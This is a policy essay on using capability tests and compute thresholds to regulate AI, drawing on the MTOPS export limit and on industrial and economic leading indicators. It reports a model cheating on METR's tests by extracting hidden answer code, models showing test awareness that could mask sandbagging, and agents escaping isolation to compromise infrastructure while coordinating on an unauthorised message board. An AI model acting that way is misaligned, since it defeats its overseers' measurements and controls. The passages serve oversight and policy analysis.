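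OpenAI had already drawn attention to this problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness, and 38.3% with the two extra features, without further training. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but its argument is sound because the company uses both features in its own products.

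ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they have different uses. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions. A harness with the developer's own features better indicates what customers can do with the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news reports, including its own, had confused the two kinds of results by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

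The higher score is usually the better guide for a safety rule. If a model can do something dangerous with tools that customers already have, a lower score without those tools is little reason to think it is safe.

### When a model cheats

Even with a good harness, testers must decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

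METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of harness. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts:

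| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

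METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Experts can therefore reach a useful judgement even when the main test fails, but here METR relied partly on the developer's information.

### When a model recognises a test

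Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test might instead seem safer, by following rules it would break in normal use, or less capable, by deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. This makes good behaviour during the test less reassuring, although it does not show that the model held back.

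METR says it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less often, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a test before release can't rule this out because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Writing a test into law

These problems make a capability threshold much harder to write than a compute threshold. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. Even under the usual method, the model could be on either side of the threshold, since the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the European Commission asks developers to estimate training compute to within 30%.

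Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the test, harness, computing budget and scoring rules, but a detailed specification would soon become outdated. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's test. His results imply that doubling the time horizon on the old version corresponds to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so an authority could not convert an old threshold to the new test by multiplying it by a fixed number.

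It may also be unclear what a test measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether tests of economically useful work measure something different from general test-taking ability. Two standard methods gave opposite answers when applied to the same data on 421 model configurations. A high score on a test of office work might therefore be weak evidence of a specific ability to do office work.

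A legal threshold would also change developers' incentives. OpenAI publicised the settings that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score because a high score makes its model look good. If a high score brought burdensome legal duties, a developer would have a reason to leave such settings off.

An independent tester should therefore control the test. The developer should have to provide every tool and setting it uses in its products, and the tester should rely on the highest score it can reproduce without the model cheating. Cheating needs a separate assessment, because a model that exploits a weakness in a test may be able to exploit similar weaknesses elsewhere.

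### Testing can come too late

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, happened during tests of this kind of ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

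Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented this attack, because the attack happened during testing. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If OpenAI never planned to release that model, a duty that starts shortly before release might never have applied to it. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold that covered GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have covered this model too.

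CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. OpenAI (2026) published an account of the incident on 21 July and its detailed findings on 26 August.

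METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, was another warning, although a different model was mainly responsible for the attack. The model's cheating made its ability hard to measure, but also showed that an OpenAI model would exploit faults in a test environment. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. That now looks too optimistic, because detection helps only if someone acts on it.

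Tests during development can therefore provide leading indicators, but only if the developer has to act on the results. A rule could require the developer to stop testing when a model escapes its environment, and to fix the weakness before continuing. The developer would need to isolate a new model securely before its first test. The required level of isolation would have to depend on compute, earlier versions of the model or the previous model's results.

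### Gains after release

A test before release can also become outdated without any change to the model, because a better harness can raise the model's performance, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can help build these tools. In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote planning and search programs for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

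Fine-tuning can add to these gains, but the effect varies by task. In 2023, OpenAI found that post-training made little difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, whereas the research that Heim and Koessler cite found large gains. People who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it in ways the developer never tested.

An authority could allow for later gains by setting its threshold below the level it considers dangerous, but it would be hard to know how far below. Better tools raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by a factor of about 1.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.9. For Astra, the factor was 1.6 at maximum reasoning effort and 5.6 at low effort. A margin based on any one of these cases could be far too small or too large for another.

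Repeated testing works better for models that developers run on their own computers than for downloadable models, which developers can't recall. Tests of downloadable models before release therefore need to include fine-tuning and the strongest tools available. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle, including after release. The Commission also encourages providers who dispute a model's classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

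### The case for capability triggers

Despite these difficulties, capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers want to control. A capability test can distinguish two models that a compute threshold treats alike, and it can correct the threshold's errors about small and large models if someone tests them.

Developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it, even though none of METR's time-horizon estimates was reliable. A law could use similar thresholds and let an expert body consider several kinds of evidence. This would be less predictable than a fixed score but harder to evade by adjusting the harness.

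The EU's law already lets the Commission move partly in this direction by adding benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold through further legislation.

A public authority would need stronger rights than METR had. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. According to METR, OpenAI's review changed none of the report's conclusions, but the company could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

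The law would also have to specify what happens when test results fall on both sides of a threshold, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the possible harm is irreversible, the authority should treat the model as above the threshold until further tests resolve the doubt. This would delay some safe models, so the authority should have a deadline for completing those tests. The developer would have good reason to provide the access and tools the testers need.

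## Checking that the early measure still tracks capability

Once an authority has capability test results from enough models, it can also use them to check whether its compute threshold still selects the right ones. A developer can know compute early, but compute is only a proxy for danger, and the connection between them can weaken while the law stays the same. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that compute is a good tool for regulation, concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it describes.

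### Where errors enter

In the chain that Heim and Koessler describe, compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Several fairly strong links can add up to a weak one. Suppose, in an invented example, that the three correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that compute is related to risk only through the links in between. The correlation between compute and risk is then

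0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5,

so compute accounts for only about a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in risk.

| Link | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Better data or a better architecture gives the same loss for fewer operations |
| Loss to capability | Some abilities jump, stall or get worse as loss falls, and post-training adds abilities that the loss does not predict |
| Capability to risk | Harm also depends on safeguards, on who wants to misuse the model, and on how well society can defend itself |

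More capability does not increase every risk. Heim and Koessler point out that a more capable model may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and they say nobody has the data to tell whether capability adds more risk than it removes.

Some of this error is scatter that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold. Drift is a bigger problem for an old law, because it moves most models in the same direction. If every developer learns to train more capable models with less compute, a threshold that was well placed at first will be too high a few years later.

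### Why the same compute now goes further

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls better algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed has kept halving at that rate in the three years since, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would now take about 4.4 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

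Reasoning training can cause a faster change. This kind of post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that they think OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the models scored 50% and 95%. The analysts estimate that the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

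Part of the difference in that comparison may come from o1-high spending longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because its scores come from one model at two points in its training. It solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

In 2025, according to the same analysis, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing so much faster. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it overtakes pre-training in about five months. After that it uses a large amount of compute, which a law that counts post-training will cover. A compute count is therefore most misleading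 when a method is new and a little computation still produces a large improvement.

A newer model can also rank below its predecessor on training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, which had not happened before in the series. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the old trend. Sacks's figure of about 10²⁷ for the leading models of late 2026 suggests that growth has since resumed, as Epoch expected.

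A reversal like this affects which models a law covers only if the two models fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then a better one with 8 × 10²⁵. California's threshold would cover only the first, while the EU's would cover both.

Distillation makes it easier to stay below a compute threshold. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Those figures come from much smaller models than today's, but the method is now common. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, or to train the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models with much of their gold-medal result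 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Finally, an operator can let a finished model compute for longer on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of the extra computation if given 100,000 times the usual amount. Newer models use extra computation better, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC Prize's standard harness with more reasoning effort.

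### How many models pass the thresholds

Although some capable models fall below a fixed threshold, cheaper computing brings other models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models will have passed the EU and Californian thresholds by the end of 2028. Its median forecast was 165 models for the EU threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 for the Californian one (45 to 148). It also forecast that the yearly increase would keep growing.

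| Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About four known or estimated, perhaps a handful more | None reported | Heim and Koessler |
| First half of 2025 | More than 30 | Grok-3, the first | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | | About 30 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | | More than 200 | Epoch AI |

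The two forecasts are fairly close. If the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP grew steadily between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030, there would be about 106 at the end of 2028, compared with 81 in the other forecast. Epoch counts only notable models, so its figures should be lower than the true total. The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP had grown from a handful to more than 30 in about a year, and it would need to grow by a little over 60% a year from there to reach 165.

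AI chip sales give no reason to expect a slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Public compute estimates are a poor basis for checking a threshold, though. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as low-precision because it inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. Such estimates can't show whether compute still tracks capability, since inferring compute from benchmark scores already assumes that it does. An authority needs the compute figures that developers report to it.

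### Is a fixed threshold the wrong tool?

The fullest case against compute thresholds predates most of these developments. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that thresholds in their current form were likely to fail. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar recommendations to policymakers.

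Hooker argues that a fixed limit suits quantities that hardly change, such as birth weight or the effect of alcohol on drivers. The relationship between compute and performance changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold will soon miss models that deserve an audit. She also finds that no law gives a reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another figure. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. It can also penalise developers for serving more people, because models that work in many languages need more compute.

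The lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models in Executive Order 14110 illustrates her point about placement. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Some of her other evidence is less convincing. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the architecture formula, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Neither model was near the EU threshold or among the most capable of its time. The example shows that old compute figures go out of date, but not that dangerous models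 will fall below a threshold near the frontier.

Caputo (2025) makes a different objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argues that nearly every major rule on frontier AI assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress. Under that assumption, regulators could watch a few large companies and roughly forecast what each new model could do. If pre-training reached a limit, perhaps because developers ran out of good text, other companies would catch up with the leaders, and regulators might have too many to follow. Companies would also compete through methods that are harder to observe.

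Caputo expected that in such a world the leaders would need fewer chips, which would make chips cheaper for everyone else. Chip sales have grown since then, which counts against that part of the scenario. He also thought scaling might resume through synthetic data and longer reasoning, and this seems closer to what happened. His concern about newcomers has held up better than his expectation about chips. *Data Insights* also reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

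Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a compute threshold. They argue that it is a first filter, so it only has to miss few dangerous models, because later tests can clear the harmless ones. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, which would give regulators time to respond. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but Epoch AI and its co-writers expect new capabilities to keep appearing at the developers that spend the most on compute.

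The reply is persuasive for the first model with a new dangerous ability, which is likely to come from a company whose models are far above the threshold, but it is much weaker for the models that follow. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available within a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. Such models can easily stay under the EU threshold, since training one with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An authority can therefore use a compute threshold to learn that an ability has arrived, and may then have several months to prepare before the ability reaches models below the threshold.

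### Which repairs keep the measure early?

Lawmakers could repair a drifting threshold in several ways, but some of the repairs would give up the early knowledge that made compute attractive.

| Repair | Can a developer know the result before training? |
|---|---|
| Revise the number | Yes |
| Tie it to the largest runs | Only if the authority publishes a figure in advance |
| Add planned post-training | Mostly, but plans change |
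| Adjust compute for better methods | No, because someone must measure the improvement |
| Add computation at the time of use | No, because it depends on the users |
| Use the developer's spending | Yes, from its budget |

The compute threshold is simple to revise, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since dangerous models need less compute, but also a reason to raise it, since more small companies can afford a given level of capability. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes the same dilemma, since a higher threshold spares startups just as small models are becoming as capable as older large ones. Cheaper chips also bring more companies under the rules, without making a model of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore think the EU's law is ambiguous when it tells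 the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency".

A threshold relative to the frontier would keep the workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecasts 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A developer could not apply this rule on its own, because its rivals keep their figures secret. The authority could solve this by publishing the threshold each January, based on the notifications it has received, and keeping it fixed for the year.

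More seriously, a relative threshold stops covering models that are as dangerous as before. If the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The authority could prevent this by raising the threshold only after tests showed that the models to be exempted were safe.

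Hooker proposes auditing roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. Her index would be a better guide to risk than compute, but a developer could not know its model's rank until competitors had released their models. Any benchmark in the index would also require a finished model. The proposal is better suited to deciding which models to audit after training.

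Regulators can add post-training compute to a model's total, as the EU already does, and still largely know the total before the model exists. But a plain sum counts every operation equally, although an operation spent on reasoning training may add far more capability than others. In principle, "effective compute" could correct for this by multiplying a model's compute by the efficiency of its methods. If a developer's methods need only a quarter of the usual compute, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵. The developer can measure that efficiency only after training, and the result depends on which test it uses. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

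*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a similar problem with counting the computation used when a model runs. The same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer could not know either result in advance.

A trigger based on a developer's spending avoids most arguments about what to count, because it covers the parent model, the reward models and the experiments as well as the final run. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The Anthropic framework of June 2026 uses a research budget of $1 billion as its spending trigger. However, spending is weak evidence about any particular model, and a small company that distils a downloadable model would stay far below the limit.

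A test can also use the cost of a single training run, but the amount of compute a fixed sum buys rises over time. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of compute prices, the $100 million in SB 1047's cost test bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They cite research that found the compute available per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 4.2 years. A cost test therefore exempts larger and larger models unless lawmakers lower the threshold.

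The most useful combination is probably a compute threshold that the authority can raise or lower, with a spending test as an alternative way to qualify. Developers can know both in advance. Neither would catch a cheap, distilled model, so the authority would still need the power to designate models after testing them.

### What happened to the MTOPS limit

The United States has had to maintain a threshold of this kind. In the 1990s, it restricted exports of powerful computers, partly because buyers could use them to design weapons. The rules measured a computer's performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A manufacturer could calculate the figure from the design, so it knew before building a machine whether exporting it would require a licence.

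Chips improved so quickly that ordinary computers kept reaching the export limit. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under the export rules. The table shows the limit for sales to military users in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year of decision | Limit, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
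| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, and most of the increases came in the last two and a half. Each change also took time to come into effect. Congress required exporters to give notice of certain sales, and the president could raise the level for those notices only 180 days after telling Congress. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

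Raising the limit stopped the rules from covering ordinary computers, but buyers could still get the performance of a large computer by connecting many small ones, each below the limit. In December 2000, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office judged the controls ineffective for this reason and called MTOPS outdated.

The Commerce Department replaced the measure in 2006. The new one, adjusted peak performance, multiplies the number of high-precision floating-point operations per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for other processors. A machine that performs a trillion such operations per second therefore scores 0.9 with vector processors and 0.3 without. The new limit was 0.75, so only the machine with vector processors would exceed it. Manufacturers could still calculate the score from the design, which shows that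 officials can improve an early measure and keep it knowable before a machine is built.

They took more than a decade to do so, and later had to raise the new limit as well. For AI, the lesson is to check what a threshold misses as well as how many models it covers. Regulators could easily see how many ordinary desktops exceeded the MTOPS limit, and they raised it repeatedly in response, but that count did not include the clusters below the limit.

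### Auditing a threshold

An authority could audit its compute threshold in three steps.

1. **Count the missed models.** Test models below the threshold and count those that would have needed extra safeguards. A random sample is a poor way to find them. If 25 of 400 models were dangerous, a random sample of 40 would include none of them about 7% of the time. The authority should instead start with models that score unusually well for their compute, models distilled from covered ones, and specialised models in fields such as biology. It should record which link in the chain failed, because better algorithms call for a lower number, while distillation may call for a different counting rule.

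2. **Count the needless inclusions.** Among the models above the threshold, count those that thorough tests found harmless, and add up what the rules cost their developers and the authority. In the EU, successful challenges to the presumption of systemic risk would provide part of this count. A high number is tolerable if the duty is a short notice, but not if it is a long delay. If the count is too high, the authority should raise the threshold only after testing the models that would drop out.

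3. **Set the next review date.** If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a threshold drifts by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and 8 in two years. The two-year interval in the FRONTIER Act is therefore too long, and Heim and Koessler suggest a check at least every couple of months. A full audit every six months is more realistic, with an earlier one whenever a new training method produces a large gain for little compute. The law should also let the authority change the number quickly in either direction, since an audit is of little use if the correction takes years.

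## Finding early indicators: experience from industrial safety, economics and democracy monitoring

An audit of a compute threshold compares an early measure with what testers find later. Safety engineers, economists and political scientists have made similar comparisons for decades. They have looked for measures that change before an explosion, a recession or the start of a dictatorship, with mixed results.

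### A refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005, workers starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid passed through pressure relief devices into a drum with a stack open to the air, overflowed and ignited, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

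The refinery's recordable injury rate had been a third of the industry average, and it fell so much in 2004 that BP gave the whole workforce a bonus, according to *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009). Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

After the explosion, BP set up a panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to review its five US refineries. The panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions come from leaks, corrosion and faulty alarms, and are so rare that they hardly affect the rate. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge air safety by how often employees miss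 work through injury.

BP also had more relevant data. Texas City recorded 399 leaks from its equipment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. But senior managers' bonuses depended mainly on costs and financial results, and the safety part covered only deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, so the bonuses gave managers no reason to act on the 52% rise in leaks.

### Two indicators for each safeguard

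The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, had been working on better indicators since three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) treats a plant's defences as a series of barriers, such as alarms and inspections, each with its own weaknesses. A major accident typically happens when several barriers fail at once.

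Under the guide, a company works out what could go wrong, identifies the barriers that prevent it, and chooses two indicators for each important barrier. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing what keeps the barrier working. The lagging indicator comes from incidents in which the barrier failed, including those in which nobody was hurt. For an alarm system, the leading indicator could be the share of tests that staff complete on time, and the lagging indicator the number of alarms that fail when needed.

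HSE calls this "dual assurance", and a company can learn more from the two indicators together than from either alone. If staff complete 98% of tests on time but six alarms fail in use, the tests are probably too infrequent or badly designed. If staff complete only 60% of tests but no alarm has failed yet, the company may still have time to catch up.

### Does it matter which indicators lead?

Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argues that both the Baker panel and HSE use "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. He finds three ways of classifying indicators in HSE's guide, and they give different answers:

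| Measure | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's contrast between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests completed on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The Baker panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but one of its main recommendations was to adopt another lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and related injuries. In Hopkins's view, BP's mistake was to measure the wrong hazard, and whether its indicators were lagging did not matter.

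He concludes that the labels matter little, and that a company should ask whether the events it counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Deaths can serve as an indicator for a whole national industry, but a single site may go years without one. The site should then count something more frequent, such as leaks or failed alarms, and count tests and audits only when failures are too rare. He argues that if Chinese coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

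The data from Texas City fit this argument. Overdue inspections, which the Baker panel considered a leading indicator, fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while leaks rose by half. The comparison is rough because the records don't cover the same categories of equipment every year.

Urban Kjellén defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators in a reply, *The safety measurement problem revisited* (2009). He proposed calling an indicator "leading" only if it changes before the level of risk does. Leaks usually fail this strict test because the risk has already risen by the time they occur. Industry has kept the terms but uses them more loosely. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) from CCPS, an industry-backed centre for chemical safety, says the line between the two is unclear for near misses and management measures.

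As with near misses in AI testing, the right label depends on which event people want to anticipate. Hopkins is right that a plant manager can repair a failed alarm without deciding which label applies. But a regulator who has to act before a particular event needs to know whether a measure will change in time.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the main refinery workers' union to develop a national standard for indicators. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples here come from the CCPS guide, which uses the same tiers.

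| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events with greater consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Events with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A near miss |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Results of a safety audit |

API considers the first two tiers suitable for public reporting and intends the other two for use within each plant. To compare companies of different sizes, CCPS divides the number of events by the hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 people work in a year.

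The system assumes that events in the lower tiers give warning of events in the higher ones. CCPS describes Tier 2 events as a leading indicator for Tier 1 because both reveal weaknesses in the same layers of protection. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) says more cautiously that a serious event might be imminent if minor ones become more frequent. This is plausible when small and large accidents share causes. Corrosion may cause both small and large leaks from a pipe, but a worker's fall from a ladder has little to do with either.

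There is surprisingly little evidence that safety indicators track the risk of major accidents. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, summarises a review of 174 documents on indicators in high-risk industries. The review found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents, and of proof that using indicators has any effect. *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?* calls the relation between many industry indicators and accident processes "questionable at least". The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) strongly recommends tracking such indicators, but warns that leading ones do not predict the future.

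Major accidents are too rare for this to show that the lower tiers are useless. Suppose 100 plants have ten major accidents in a decade, and the 50 plants with the most Tier 2 events are twice as dangerous as the others. Those 50 would have about seven of the ten accidents, but they would have seven or more about 17% of the time even if they were no more dangerous than the others. A company with five refineries could not tell from its own records whether Tier 2 events predict major accidents.

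A convincing test would need records from a whole industry over many years. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) combined US records of workplace injuries with records of major chemical accidents from 1996 to 2000. Applying the same method to Tier 2 events and later Tier 1 accidents would directly test whether Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 accidents.

Such a test would also need stable definitions. The 2021 revision moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and stopped counting releases of moderate ones. CCPS acknowledges that the number of reported events may fall as a result, even if companies release just as much.

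### How the Leading Economic Index works

Economists have had more events to test their indicators against. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates US recessions and has identified nine that began between 1960 and 2020. Its announcements are reliable but late. It announced the recession that began after December 2007 only in December 2008, after Lehman Brothers had collapsed.

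The Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes its Leading Economic Index every month to give early warning of changes in the economy. The index has ten components: factory working hours, new claims for unemployment insurance, three measures of manufacturers' new orders, building permits, share prices, credit conditions, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and consumers' expectations. Several of these change early for obvious reasons. For example, builders need permits before they build, and factories often cut hours before they dismiss workers.

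The Conference Board combines the components in three steps:

1. It calculates each component's change since the previous month. For most components, the formula is 200 × (new − old) ÷ (new + old). A rise from 100 to 110 gives +9.5, and a fall back to 100 gives −9.5, so the two cancel out. For unemployment claims, it reverses the sign, because a rise is bad news.
2. It gives volatile components less weight. If factory hours typically change by 0.5% a month and building permits by 5%, a 0.5% fall in hours counts as much as a 5% fall in permits.
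3. It adds the weighted changes together, adjusts the total to match the economy's long-term trend, and uses the result to update the index.

Researchers validate the index by comparing its peaks and troughs with the dates of past recessions. The Conference Board puts the average lead at about seven months, although it varies considerably. The index peaked in 2006, more than a year before the recession that followed the housing boom. It could not have given useful warning of the 2020 recession, because building permits and factory orders contain no information about a coming pandemic.

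Tests on past data can also make an index look more accurate than it is. Its designers choose components that worked in earlier recessions, and statistical agencies later correct the underlying data. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested an earlier version of the index in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), using only the figures available at the time of each forecast. The index performed substantially worse than in studies that used the final, revised data.

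Indicators can also stop working. In 2012, the Conference Board removed the money supply from the index because it was no longer a reliable guide, and added a measure of credit conditions. The revised index fitted the 2007–09 recession better, but it did not exist until after that recession.

### The recession that did not come

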